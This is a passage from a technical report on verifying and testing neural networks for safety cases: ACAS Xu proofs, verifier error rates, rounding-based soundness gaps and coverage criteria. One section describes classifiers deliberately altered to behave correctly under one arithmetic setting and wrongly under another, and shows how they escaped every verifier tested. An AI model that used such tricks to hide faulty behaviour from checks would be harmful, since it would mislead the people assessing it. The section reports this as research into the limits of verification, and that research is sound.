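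A uniform profile is unrealistic, since nearly every image drawn from it would look like static. Real inputs occupy a tiny part of the space, and the proved regions might cover a larger share of that part. An assessor could check by drawing fresh images from the real profile and counting how many land in a proved region, which requires no labels. If all of 30,000 independent images landed inside, the assessor could be 95% confident that $\epsilon$ is at most 0.0001. In practice very few would, because a new 7 would have to match one of the 60,000 images to within 0.3 at all 784 pixels, and shifting a digit sideways by one pixel turns many of the pixels along its edges from black to white.

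The bound would then depend on statistical testing, and the same sample could give a tighter bound without any proofs. Suppose 990 of 1,000 fresh images fall inside proved regions, and the network labels all 1,000 correctly. The coverage figure cannot support a bound below 1%, but the labelled test supports one of about 0.3% with 95% confidence. Using the regions avoids the need to label new images but gives a looser bound.

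Proofs are more useful when the profile may shift slightly. One of the certified networks in the previous section labelled 83.5% of its 10,000 test images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66.0% for changes of up to 2/255. If the images in use come from the same profile as the test images, the ordinary error rate of 16.5% is the relevant estimate and the proofs add nothing. If the vehicle's camera ages and alters each colour value by an unknown amount of up to 2/255, the 16.5% may no longer apply, but the proofs still limit the error rate to 34%, plus about 1.2 points for sampling error. That limit is far too high for a safety case, but it holds for every pattern of ageing within that range.

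Dong and colleagues think a network can very rarely be made robust to every change to every input. They instead estimate how often it fails in each region and weight those estimates by the profile.

### Aircraft collision avoidance, with five inputs

The prospects are better for the ACAS Xu networks. Their five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. Engineers trained the networks to reproduce a large table of scores for the five possible advisories, and the system gives the advisory with the lowest score. Each of the 45 networks handles one combination of the previous advisory and the time left until the aircraft are at the same height.

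Researchers usually check ten properties. Four apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, which makes 186 problems. One of the four is that "clear of conflict" must not have the best score when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. One of the six is that the advisory must be a strong right turn when the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left. A proof covers every combination of distance, angle and speed within the stated ranges. The assessor therefore doesn't need to know how often each combination occurs, because an error proved absent from those ranges adds nothing to the pfd there under any profile.

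Ladner and colleagues report that 139 of the 186 properties hold and 47 do not. Most of the violations concern a single property, which requires that "clear of conflict" not have the worst score of the five when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Violating it would probably cause an unnecessary advisory. A counterexample also doesn't show how often the failure occurs, since the network might violate the property at a few isolated points or across half the region. To estimate the pfd, the assessor would still have to measure the size of the failing part and weight it by the profile.

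ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, so developers could try to cover the whole space. Dividing each input range into ten parts gives 100,000 boxes per network and 4.5 million in total. At an average of one second each, the checks would take 52 days on one computer, or less if several shared the work. Boxes that the verifier could not prove would count towards $\epsilon$. During flight, a simple monitor could also compare the five inputs with the list of proved boxes and hand over to another system if the current state is outside them. Bensalem and colleagues point out that a monitor strict enough to reject every input would make any network safe but useless. The MNIST calculation suggests that a monitor for images would reject almost every input, but one for ACAS Xu might reject only a small part of the space.

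Specifying the right advisory for each box is harder. The ten properties cover only parts of the space, and some rule out just one bad advisory. A network can satisfy the rule about approaching aircraft and still advise a turn in the wrong direction. The original table could supply more complete requirements, but some boxes would cross the boundary between two advisories, and the table might be wrong.

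The properties also describe single decisions, while a collision results from a sequence of them. Each advisory alters the aircraft's course and can change which network is used next, because every network corresponds to a previous advisory. None of the ten properties rules out advisories that alternate between left and right until it is too late to turn. A proof that the aircraft never collide would need to model how they move, how quickly the pilot responds, what the other aircraft does and how accurate the sensors are, none of which the 139 proofs address.

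Verifiers can handle this kind of problem for smaller systems. One set of problems in the competition concerns a network that controls a simulated drone moving in two dimensions. The verifier has to check a stability condition based on a Lyapunov function, a quantity resembling energy that must keep falling as the drone settles. Two verifiers, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, solved all 80 problems in 2026, proving 68 and finding counterexamples to 12. A small second network represents the drone's motion, so, as with the cersyve problems, the proofs apply to a real drone only if that network is accurate.

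### Small pixel changes and real hazards

For image classifiers, most proofs concern small, independent changes to pixels. An attacker could use such changes to fool the network, but they are much too severe as a model of camera noise. If a score responds equally strongly to each of 3,072 colour values, an attacker who moves every value by one level in the most harmful direction changes the score by 3,072 units. Noise that moves each value up or down by one level at random typically changes the score by only about $\sqrt{3{,}072}$, or 55 units, because most of the effects cancel. A network can therefore fail the verifier's test and still classify noisy images well.

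The competition's traffic-sign problems are a good example. The proposers trained three networks on German road signs, with weights restricted to +1 and −1, then chose three test images for each and allowed every pixel to change by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 levels. In 2026 α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of the 45 resulting properties, and no verifier proved any of them. The most accurate of these networks still labels 96.5% of German test signs correctly. Its accuracy falls to 88.2% on Belgian signs and 81.5% on Chinese ones, so its error rate is three to five times as high on foreign signs. For a car that might be driven abroad, the change of country threatens reliability much more than the counterexamples do, and proofs about small pixel changes would not cover it.

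Weather also causes changes outside the usual regions. Fog that mixes 20% white into an image brightens a black pixel by 51 levels, while many robustness problems allow changes of only one or two. But the pixels don't change independently. In the simplest model, a single number, the thickness of the fog, determines the change to every pixel. Developers can add this model's formula as an extra layer in front of the network, so that the verifier has only one input to vary. Real fog obscures distant objects more, so a better formula would have to include distance.

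Camera movement is harder to verify. The MetaRoom benchmark tests whether networks that recognise 20 kinds of indoor object keep the same label as the camera moves forwards or backwards or turns. It uses a detailed three-dimensional scan of the room to calculate the range of each pixel's brightness over the movement. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 properties and found counterexamples to 6. However, the movements are about 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees, far smaller than a vehicle's vibration.

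Larger movements could be divided into many small ones. Covering 1 centimetre along a line would take about 500 ranges of the size used in MetaRoom, which is manageable, but 500 ranges for each of the six ways a camera can move or turn would give about $1.6 \times 10^{16}$ combinations. The verifier lets each pixel vary separately within its range, so a counterexample may be an image that no camera position would produce. This doesn't weaken the proofs, because the pixel ranges include every image that the movement can produce.

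An image-generating network can reduce the number of inputs further. In one problem set, a generator creates a road scene from the distance to the vehicle ahead and four numbers that describe the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the image, and the verifier checks that the estimate is close to the distance used to generate the image. α,β-CROWN proved 8 of the 21 properties and found counterexamples to 12. In another set, a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images, which a generator creates from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers for the surroundings. For 59 of 60 properties, verifiers proved that the steering command stays close to a simple linear formula. Engineers can then use the formula, with an allowance for the difference, to analyse how the aircraft moves over time.

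With only four or five inputs, these problems resemble ACAS Xu, and covering the whole input range becomes realistic. But the proofs cover only images the generator can produce, which might not include wet tarmac at sunset. A sample of real images could show how often the generator can reproduce what the camera sees, but that coverage figure would again be statistical. Bensalem and colleagues consider it infeasible in practice to guarantee that no failure will occur, because the environment is uncertain, and that uncertainty remains even with faster verifiers.

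### Wrong answers from verifiers

The bound also assumes that the proofs are correct, and the competitions provide some evidence about this. The table shows how many main-track answers were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, for verifiers that took part in both years.

| Verifier | 2025, strict check | 2025, tolerance of 0.000001 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
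| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |

The figures combine false proofs, which can hide a danger, with invalid counterexamples, which mostly waste the developers' time. Agate, a new verifier in 2026, had 955 faulty answers, and its developer attributes invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that writes them out. SobolBox relies on sampling, so some false proofs are to be expected.

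There are two columns for 2025 because the organisers met a problem they had not seen in earlier competitions. Kaulen and colleagues found that an input could violate a property on one computer and satisfy it on another, because the machines rounded numbers differently. They therefore scored the results twice, once strictly and once accepting counterexamples that fell short of a violation by up to a millionth. Accepting these raised the number of faulty answers from 62 to 495.

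Many of the proofs counted as extra faults may be correct. Suppose an output must stay below 1 and its highest possible value is 0.9999995. A proof of this property is correct, but with the tolerance, the input that produces the highest value counts as a counterexample. The organisers changed the rule in 2026, so a counterexample that falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001 now earns full points but cannot count against another verifier's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the classification of borderline cases still depends on how the reference software rounds.

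False proofs can also go unnoticed. For most problems nobody knows the right answer in advance, so the organisers discover a false proof only if another verifier finds a valid counterexample. SoundnessBench, a problem set from the α,β-CROWN team, addresses this by planting counterexamples that ordinary searches are unlikely to find. In 2025 every problem in the set had a planted counterexample, so any claimed proof probably meant a bug. On the 60 problems in the 2026 version, Vibecheck found 39 counterexamples with no faulty answers, α,β-CROWN found 45 with one faulty answer, and NeuralSAT found 13 with eight. PyRAT found only seven but gave no faulty answers, which is better for a safety case than guessing.

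Even a low rate of false proofs can matter when the target is strict. α,β-CROWN had one faulty answer in 2026 against 3,164 correct ones. If 1 in 3,000 proofs was false, a safety case that used 10,000 proofs of equal weight would include about three false ones. They could add 0.0003 to the pfd, which is three times a target of 0.0001. The actual rate could be higher or lower, because the competition problems are not a random sample of real uses. The errors could also be strongly dependent, since a bug in how the verifier treats one type of layer could invalidate every proof about a network with that type of layer.

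### Rounding and the deployed network

Even if a verifier has no bugs, its proof may not hold for the network as it runs on a computer. Verifiers treat a network as a mathematical function over exact real numbers, but a computer stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds the result of each operation, so the order of operations can affect the answer. In standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ gives 1 if the subtraction is done first, but 0 if the computer works from left to right, because $2^{53} + 1$ has too many binary digits to store and is rounded to $2^{53}$.

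*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its proofs hold for the exact function, and practically sound if they hold for the network as it runs on the deployed hardware and software. The paper proves that, for the main methods of calculating bounds, theoretical soundness does not guarantee practical soundness. The order of additions, which affects rounding error, can depend on the processor, the software library and even the number of images processed at once, and on some systems it varies from run to run.

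To test this, Szász and colleagues altered a digit classifier to work normally under some conditions and give wrong labels under others. One version labelled 98.11% of test digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic but only 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic, with the same weights. Another, run on a graphics processor, labelled 0.11% correctly when it processed one image at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten. The researchers then ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on 100 images. All of them caught the version that depended on the number of images, but none caught the version that went wrong at a different precision from the verifier's own. All of them also missed the hardest version based on the order of additions, although it never malfunctioned in the eight environments the researchers tried.

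Earlier attacks had narrower targets. Szász and colleagues describe one by Jia and Rinard (2021) that works only if the verifier and the deployed network use different precision. Another, by Zombori and colleagues in the same year, exploits rounding inside the optimisation programs that some verifiers use. It caused wrong results in three of the verifiers in the 2025 tests, but not in those that relied on bound propagation alone.

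How much this matters depends on where the network comes from. The altered networks were built to deceive, so they mainly matter to anyone who verifies a network from an untrusted supplier. In a network that nobody has tampered with, rounding usually changes the scores only slightly and can change the label only for inputs where two scores are almost equal. The hardware-dependent counterexamples of 2025 show that such inputs exist, but they add little to the pfd unless they are common in the operational profile.

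### Making the proofs more trustworthy

One remedy is for the verifier to account for its own rounding errors by rounding upper bounds up and lower bounds down. PyRAT's developers claim this floating-point soundness for runs on an ordinary processor. Rounding this way prevents the verifier's rounding errors from producing false proofs about the exact function. DeepPoly and DeepZ, two of the verifiers that Szász and colleagues tested, have the same protection but still missed altered networks, because the deployed network did not compute the exact function.

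Separately checked proofs protect against bugs in the verifier. The verifier records how it divided the problem and why each part is safe, and a much simpler program checks the record. For the two-unit network from the previous section, whose output $y$ must never exceed 1.5 for inputs between −1 and 1, the record would list two parts, $x \ge 0$ and $x \le 0$. In the first part, $y$ equals $x$, so a counterexample would need $x > 1.5$ and $x \le 1$, which is impossible. In the second, $y$ equals $-x$ and the same argument applies. The checker confirms that the two parts cover the whole range and that each contradiction follows. It can use exact fractions to avoid rounding.

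A proof for a large network might contain millions of parts, so it could take a long time to write and check. Researchers, including NeuralSAT's developers, are working on such proofs. A checked proof would greatly reduce the doubt about the tool that Zhao and colleagues include in $\theta$, but not the doubts about labels, the profile and the deployed arithmetic.

Developers can close the last of these gaps by verifying the network exactly as it will run. Szász and colleagues note that bound propagation is practically sound if the deployed system always performs its operations in the same order and the verifier uses that order with the same precision and rounding. The developers would have to fix the processor, the library and the number of images per run, and repeat the verification if any of these changed. Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers as whole multiples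 of a small unit, so additions give the same result in any order as long as no total grows too large to store. The rounding error from other operations has a known limit, which a verifier can include in its bounds.

A pure reliability claim can tolerate some mismatch between the exact network and the deployed one. As with a network converted for an onboard computer, the deployed network's pfd is at most the exact network's pfd plus the probability that their labels differ. Developers can estimate that probability by running a high-precision version alongside the deployed one on unlabelled operational images. A claim about resistance to attack can't rely on this bound, because an attacker would look for the rare inputs on which the two versions disagree.

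## How coverage-guided testing works

Testing only requires running a network, so it works on networks too large for formal verification. Developers still need a way to decide which inputs to try, and coverage-guided testing uses the network's internal activity to choose them. A program alters images from an existing collection, records how the units inside the network respond, and keeps the altered images that cause new kinds of response.

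Coverage-guided testing comes from conventional software, where testers measure what share of a program's statements their tests have run. In *DeepGauge*, Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018) mention a space-industry standard, ECSS-E-ST-40C, that requires tests to run 100% of the statements in two levels of critical software. Testers learn little about a neural network from this measure, because nearly every input runs the same code. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) ran 15 networks on ten random inputs each. The inputs ran every line of code in all 15 networks, but no more than 34% of the units in any network gave a high output.

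### The testing loop

Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, surveyed 89 papers on the method. The typical tool they describe repeats a short loop:

```
queue    <- starting images ("seeds") with known labels
covered  <- internal behaviours that the seeds trigger
failures <- empty list

repeat until time runs out or coverage reaches its target:
    seed <- choose an image from queue
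    test <- alter(seed)
    if test is too different from its original image:
        discard test and start the next round
    output, activity <- run the network on test
    if the test oracle rejects output:
        add test to failures
    if activity includes a behaviour not in covered:
        add test to queue
        add the new behaviour to covered
```

Suppose the submarine's developers start with a clear picture of a pipe. The program darkens it slightly, and the classifier still outputs "pipe", but one unit becomes active for the first time, so the program adds the darker picture to the queue. In a later round, the program tilts that picture, the classifier outputs "rock", and the program adds the tilted picture to the list of failures. A program that always started again from the clear picture might never have combined the two changes. Because changes build up, the program has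 to compare each test with the original picture, not just with the previous version.

Tools differ in how they carry out each step. For images, they change the brightness or contrast, shift, rotate or blur the image, or add artificial fog and rain. For text, they replace words with synonyms, and for speech, they add noise or change the speed. Many tools pick seeds at random, but DeepHunter favours those it has used least, and others favour images on which the network has low confidence.

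### Deciding whether an output is wrong

An altered image has no label of its own, and paying people to label thousands of them would defeat the purpose of an automatic search. Software testers call this the oracle problem.

The most common solution is to assume that a small alteration leaves the correct label unchanged. In *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018) count a test as passed if the network gives it the same label as a nearby image from a correctly labelled set. This checks local robustness at single points, so developers again have to discard originals that the network mislabels and alterations that change what the picture shows. Guo and colleagues cite a comparison of test generators by Riccio and colleagues, who found that the generated inputs often no longer matched their original labels.

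Another solution is to run several networks on the same image. If they disagree, at least one is wrong, provided that the image has a single correct label. Pei and colleagues tested networks in groups of three and suggested using the majority's answer as the label. This method misses any mistake that all the networks share, a serious limitation because networks' errors are often correlated. It works much better for comparing a network with the version converted for an onboard computer, because there the disagreement is the failure developers are looking for. The tool DiverGet searches for such disagreements in networks that classify satellite-style images with many colour bands.

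Developers can also use metamorphic testing, which checks a known relation between inputs and outputs. If they shift a street scene 10 pixels to the right, a pedestrian detector should shift its bounding box by the same amount. They can check this without knowing where the correct box is. For outputs that vary continuously, the relation needs a tolerance. DeepTest, a tool for self-driving cars, allows the steering error on an altered image to be up to λ times the mean squared error on the original images. The tester chooses λ, and a higher value reduces false alarms but hides more real errors.

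A generator can also produce an image to match a given label. In *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance*, Byun and Rayadurgam (2020) used this method to test a digit classifier that was 99.15% accurate. They needed 300,256 generated digits and about six minutes to find 1,000 apparent failures. They then spent 28 minutes inspecting them and accepted 663 as real failures. The rest had the wrong label or would have confused a person too. So even with an automatic oracle, someone has to inspect the failures before counting them.

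### Neuron coverage

A coverage criterion defines which internal behaviours count as new. The simplest is neuron coverage, which Pei and colleagues introduced in 2017. A test covers a unit if the unit's output is above a threshold $t$. For a set of tests $T$ and a network with units $N$,

$$\text{NC}(T) \;=\; \frac{|\{n \in N : \text{out}(n, x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{|N|}$$

(The formula in *DeepXplore* has "for all" in place of "for some", but the text makes the meaning clear.)

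A network with two inputs, $x$ and $y$, and two hidden layers of two units each is small enough to work through by hand:

$$a_1 = \text{ReLU}(x - y), \quad a_2 = \text{ReLU}(y), \quad b_1 = \text{ReLU}(a_2 - a_1), \quad b_2 = \text{ReLU}(a_1 + a_2 - 6)$$

| Test | $x$ | $y$ | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $b_1$ | $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

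With a threshold of 0, test 1 covers $a_2$ and $b_1$, so neuron coverage is 50%. Test 2 adds $a_1$, which raises coverage to 75%, and test 3 adds $b_2$, which raises it to 100%. With a threshold of 2, the same three tests cover only $a_1$ and $b_2$, so coverage is 50%.

Neuron coverage is based on the assumption that each unit detects its own feature of the input, so a unit that never becomes active represents an untested rule. Pei and colleagues found some support for this in a digit classifier with 268 units, where two images of the same digit activated about 74 units in common on average, and images of different digits only about 46. Each image activated about 84 units, so even images of different digits shared more than half of their active units.

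### Ranges of activity

Neuron coverage treats an output of 3 and an output of 8 alike. Ma and colleagues distinguish them by first recording the lowest and highest output of each unit on the training data. They divide this range into $k$ equal sections and count how many the tests reach:

$$\text{KMNC}(T, k) \;=\; \frac{\sum_{n \in N} \big(\text{number of sections of } n \text{ that } T \text{ reaches}\big)}{k \times |N|}$$

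Suppose $a_1$ ranged from 0 to 4 in training and $k$ is 4. Test 1 reaches the lowest section and test 2 the highest, so the tests cover two of the four sections for $a_1$. Test 3's value of 8 is outside the range and doesn't count.

A companion measure, neuron boundary coverage, counts only outputs outside the training range. Each unit has two targets, one above its highest training output and one below its lowest:

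$$\text{NBC}(T) \;=\; \frac{\text{units that } T \text{ pushes above their range} \;+\; \text{units that } T \text{ pushes below it}}{2 \times |N|}$$

Test 3 reaches the upper target for $a_1$. No test can reach the lower target, because a ReLU never outputs less than zero. ReLU networks can therefore seldom score much above 50%. Strong neuron activation coverage avoids this problem by counting only the upper targets.

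These measures assume that different output ranges correspond to different behaviours. Values inside the training range are supposed to represent the network's normal function, and values outside it unusual cases. Errors may occur in both. As *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) points out, Ma and colleagues used existing attack algorithms to produce extra inputs, and these inputs raised coverage. They did not develop a test generator for their criteria.

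### Cause and effect between layers

The next group of criteria adapts a test rule from aviation software called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Guidance for the most critical airborne software includes it. A decision is a choice in a program, and its conditions are the true-or-false statements it depends on. The tests must show that each condition can change the decision by itself. Sun and colleagues give the example

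$$\big((a > 3) \text{ or } (b = 0)\big) \text{ and } (c \neq 4)$$

and four tests that satisfy the rule:

| Test | $a > 3$ | $b = 0$ | $c \neq 4$ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | false | true | false | false |
| B | true | false | true | true |
| C | false | false | true | false |
| D | false | true | true | true |

Tests B and C differ only in the first condition and give different decisions, which shows that the first condition can change the decision by itself. Tests C and D show the same for the second condition, and tests A and D for the third.

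For a network, Sun and colleagues treat a unit as a decision and the units in the layer before it as the conditions. Their closest equivalent to the aviation rule is sign-sign coverage. Two tests cover a pair of units, $i$ in one layer and $j$ in the next, if

- $i$ switches between active and inactive,
- every other unit in the same layer as $i$ stays in its mode, and
- $j$ switches too.

Coverage is the share of all such pairs that the tests cover. In the small network, $a_1$ switches on between tests 1 and 2, $a_2$ stays active, and $b_1$ switches off, so these tests cover the pair ($a_1$, $b_1$). Tests 1 and 3 cover ($a_1$, $b_2$). The tests cover neither pair that starts with $a_2$, because $a_2$ is active in every test. Sign-sign coverage is therefore 50%, although neuron coverage is 100%.

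Three variants allow for changes in value. In value-sign coverage, no unit in the earlier layer changes mode, but a change in that layer's outputs still switches $j$. For example, between tests 2 and 3, $a_1$ rises from 3 to 8 and $b_2$ becomes active. In sign-value coverage, $i$ alone changes mode, and $j$ stays in its mode but changes by a large amount. Value-value coverage requires a large change in $j$ without any change of mode. Developers must decide what counts as large. In their experiments, Sun and colleagues used a factor of 2 for sign-value coverage and 5 for value-value coverage.

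These criteria assume that later layers combine simple features into more complex ones, and that tests should show how each simple feature affects the result. They are stricter than neuron coverage. Complete sign-sign coverage implies complete neuron coverage with a threshold of zero, because a unit that switches between two tests must be active in one of them. The strictest option would be to test every combination of modes, but there are far too many.

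*An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) measured how much of three networks the standard test sets already cover. LeNet-5 classifies handwritten digits, ResNet20 classifies small photographs, and TinyTaxiNet estimates an aircraft's position on a runway.

| Criterion | LeNet-5 | ResNet20 | TinyTaxiNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | 96.1% | 100% | 67.7% |
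| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.5 | 74.0% | 99.2% | 61.8% |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 67.1% | 14.0% | 52.9% |
| Multisection, 10 sections | 90.7% | 98.8% | 62.4% |
| Multisection, 1,000 sections | 59.1% | 71.2% | 43.5% |
| Boundary | 0.6% | 5.6% | 2.0% |
| Sign-sign | 10.6% | 24.7% | 27.6% |

Boundary coverage is low because the test images resemble the training images, so a generator that aims to increase it has to produce more unusual inputs. Coverage depends on the settings as much as on the criterion. For ResNet20, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 reduces neuron coverage from 99.2% to 14.0% on the same tests. A coverage figure in a safety case therefore can't be interpreted unless the developers also give the settings.

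### Surprise and spread

Surprise coverage, which dates from 2019, compares each test with the training data. The list of unit outputs that an input produces is its trace, and a test's surprise measures how far its trace is from those of the training examples. The tester divides the range of surprise values into equal buckets:

$$\text{SC}(T) \;=\; \frac{\text{buckets that contain at least one test in } T}{\text{all buckets}}$$

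Suppose the nearest training example to all three tests gave $a_1 = 0$ and $a_2 = 2$. Counting only the first layer, the tests are 0, 3 and about 8.1 away from it. If there are five buckets, each 2 units wide, the tests fall into three of the five, so coverage is 60%. One common version divides the distance by how far that training example is from the nearest one with a different label. The assumption behind distance-based coverage is that a good set of tests ranges from familiar inputs to very unfamiliar ones.

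Neural Coverage (NLC), which Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses neither thresholds nor buckets. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, describe it as the only criterion to meet all eight of the design requirements that Yuan and colleagues set out. One is that the measure should use a unit's continuous output, and another is that it should reflect how units vary together. For a layer $l$ with $m$ units,

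$$\text{NLC}_l \;=\; \frac{1}{m^2} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \big|\text{cov}(n_i, n_j)\big|$$

where $\text{cov}(n_i, n_j)$ is the covariance of two units' outputs over the tests, or the variance if $i$ and $j$ are the same unit. The network's score is the sum over its layers.

For tests 1 and 2, $a_1$ has a variance of 2.25 and $a_2$ never changes, so the first layer scores 2.25 / 4, or about 0.56. Adding test 3 changes the variances to 10.9 and 0.2 and the covariance to −1.4, which raises the score to (10.9 + 0.2 + 1.4 + 1.4) / 4, or about 3.5. A wider spread of outputs counts as more thorough testing under this measure. Unlike a percentage, the score has no maximum, and it can fall when developers add tests.

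### Coverage of the input domain

Other criteria measure how well the tests cover the kinds of input the network might receive, rather than its internal activity. For example, Cheng and colleagues count pairs of driving conditions, such as rain with a left-hand bend. People must list the conditions and record which ones each photograph shows.

Byun and Rayadurgam replace the list with features learned by a second network, a variational autoencoder. Its encoder reduces each image to a few numbers called latent variables, and its decoder reconstructs the image from them. One latent variable might correspond roughly to the thickness of a handwritten stroke, though nobody controls which features the encoder learns. They use eight latent variables and divide each into three sections that are equally probable under the model. This gives $3^8$ = 6,561 combinations, and coverage is the share of them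 that the tests reach.

They then compared this measure with neuron coverage on ten sets of images, one for each digit, and on all ten sets combined. Combination coverage was between 14% and 30% for the single-digit sets and 84% for the combined set. Neuron coverage was about 73% in every case, so it couldn't distinguish a test set containing only sevens from one containing every digit.

A later criterion, Input Distribution Coverage, removes latent variables that carry only noise and filters out unrealistic inputs. Another method, for automated driving, places test scenarios on a two-dimensional map according to the features that most affect safety, and measures how much of the map the scenarios cover.

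Input-domain coverage stays the same when developers retrain the network, because it depends only on the tests. It also works when a supplier won't reveal the weights. However, it can't detect a weakness specific to one network. Two images may fall into the same combination of sections and still activate very different units. The autoencoder may also have no latent variable for fog if it learned from images without fog.

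### Calculating the next test

Random changes to an input can take a very long time to trigger a rare behaviour. Pei and colleagues compare this to a program with a bug that appears for only one input number. If the number has 32 bits, a random guess finds it about once in 4 billion tries. A tool with access to the network's weights can instead calculate which way to change the input.

DeepXplore does this with several networks at once. It starts from an image to which all of them give the same label $c$, picks one network $j$ and one inactive unit $n$, and changes the image step by step to increase

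$$\sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] \;-\; \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] \;+\; \lambda_2 f_n(x)$$

where $F_k(x)[c]$ is the probability that network $k$ gives to label $c$ and $f_n(x)$ is the unit's output. The first two terms push network $j$ away from the label while the others keep it, and the last term increases coverage. At each step the tool calculates the slope of this expression with respect to every pixel and moves the image uphill. Users can restrict the changes, for example to making the whole image lighter or darker, covering one rectangle, or adding small black patches that imitate dirt on the lens. In one case a driving network correctly steered left on the original image but right, into a guardrail, on a slightly darker copy.

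Pei and colleagues also ran the search without the coverage term, using 2,000 images of digits as seeds. In one of three comparisons, including the term raised neuron coverage from 69.4% to 70.6% but reduced the number of disagreements found from 871 to 776. The altered images were further from their originals on average. Pei and colleagues interpret this as greater diversity, but images can be far from their originals and still resemble one another.

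Concolic testing finds new test inputs by exact solving instead of by following gradients. The name combines "concrete" and "symbolic" because the tool runs the network on a concrete input, then describes the result with equations. As in verification, a ReLU network is linear once the mode of every unit is fixed. The tool can therefore copy the modes from the concrete run, change the one being tested, and use linear programming to find the nearest input that produces the new set of modes.

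In the small network, suppose the tool starts from test 2, with $x = 5$ and $y = 2$, and has to activate $b_2$ while keeping $a_1$ and $a_2$ active. Then $a_1 + a_2 - 6$ equals $(x - y) + y - 6$, or $x - 6$, so the solver can raise $x$ to just above 6 and leave $y$ at 2. The input (6.01, 2) activates $b_2$ and, together with test 2, gives value-sign coverage of the pair ($a_1$, $b_2$), if the tester accepts such a small change in $a_1$. If the equations have no solution, no input with the required modes exists, and the tool can try another seed.

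Sun and colleagues used this method on ten digit classifiers with between 152 and 378 hidden units. It achieved sign-sign coverage of 87% to 100%. Between 6% and 19% of the resulting test pairs were adversarial examples, meaning two similar images that the network labels differently. Generating tests is much easier than verification because it requires only one solution for each target. But the linear programs become too large for networks with millions of units, so Sun and colleagues switch to a gradient-based search. This search is faster, but it may fail to find a suitable input even when one exists.

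### Where developers can use it

Most published work concerns image classifiers. Of the 89 papers that Guo and colleagues surveyed, 64 used the MNIST digits and 48 used the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Researchers have also tested speech recognisers, malware detectors and programs that summarise code. Some researchers use coverage to choose which unlabelled images are worth paying people to label.

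Networks that process sequences need different criteria, because their behaviour depends on earlier inputs. For recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next, DeepStellar groups the memory's values into states and measures how many states and transitions the tests reach. For networks that learn by trial and error, such as those that play games, other criteria count combinations of situations and actions. For controllers, the tool FalsifyAI identifies which units become active within a time window and which stay active throughout it.

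Language models have received much less attention. MNCOVER, which tests transformers that process text, divides the outputs in the attention layers into sections, both for individual words and for the links between pairs of words, and leaves out the less relevant ones. In 2025 Guo and colleagues still described coverage-guided testing of GPT-style models as largely unexplored. Recording the activity of such a model can involve billions of values, and most existing tools recalculate coverage from scratch after each new input. The oracle is also harder to define. A test of a classifier can check whether the label changed, but a language model can give the same correct answer in many different words, so a similar check would report harmless rewording as failure.

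## What a coverage figure says about reliability

A network can violate a requirement even when a set of tests reaches 100% coverage without a failure. For example, the two-unit network from the explanation of verification takes an input $x$ between −1 and 1 and outputs its absolute value, $y = |x|$. The tests $x = 1$ and $x = -1$ each activate a different hidden unit, so neuron coverage is 100%, and both satisfy the requirement that $y$ be at least 0.1. But the network violates that requirement whenever $x$ lies between −0.1 and 0.1, which is 10% of inputs if every value is equally likely.

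If the requirement were $y \ge 0.9$, the same two tests would still pass, but 90% of inputs would fail. A network can therefore reach full coverage without failing a test and still have almost any failure probability (pfd).

A coverage figure would give a bound if all the inputs that trigger the same behaviour were right or wrong together, because one test of each behaviour would then be enough. In this network, 0.05 and 1 both activate only the first unit, yet 0.05 fails and 1 passes. Dividing each unit's range into sections and testing every section can expose such failures, but only if the sections are small enough. With ten sections per unit, eighteen tests at ±0.15, ±0.25, ..., ±0.95 reach every section, since each unit outputs zero while the other is active, and all eighteen pass. With 20 sections, full coverage would require a test between 0.05 and 0.1, which would fail. But if the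 requirement were $y \ge 0.01$, the tests could again miss the failing inputs. These criteria also count each unit separately, whereas a mistake in a large classifier may depend on a combination of many units.

Full neuron coverage can take very little testing in practice too. In *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, Sekhon and Fleming (2019) reached it with two images on LeNet-1, a small digit classifier, using a threshold of zero. Most images activate all of that network's units. Sekhon and Fleming found many more failures after coverage had reached 100%.

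Sekhon and Fleming also tried a stricter criterion. For two units in one layer and one in the next, the tests must produce every on-off combination of each pair. On three networks that classify digits, 550 generated tests reached 98.5% neuron coverage on average but only 31% on the stricter criterion.

### Coverage and failures in experiments

Coverage could still be useful if tests with higher coverage usually found more failures. When Ma and colleagues added attack images to ordinary tests, coverage increased. For example, it rose from 9.1% to 16.2% on the boundary criterion for LeNet-4, another digit classifier. The images also exposed mistakes, so the researchers suggested that higher coverage might mean a better chance of finding defects.

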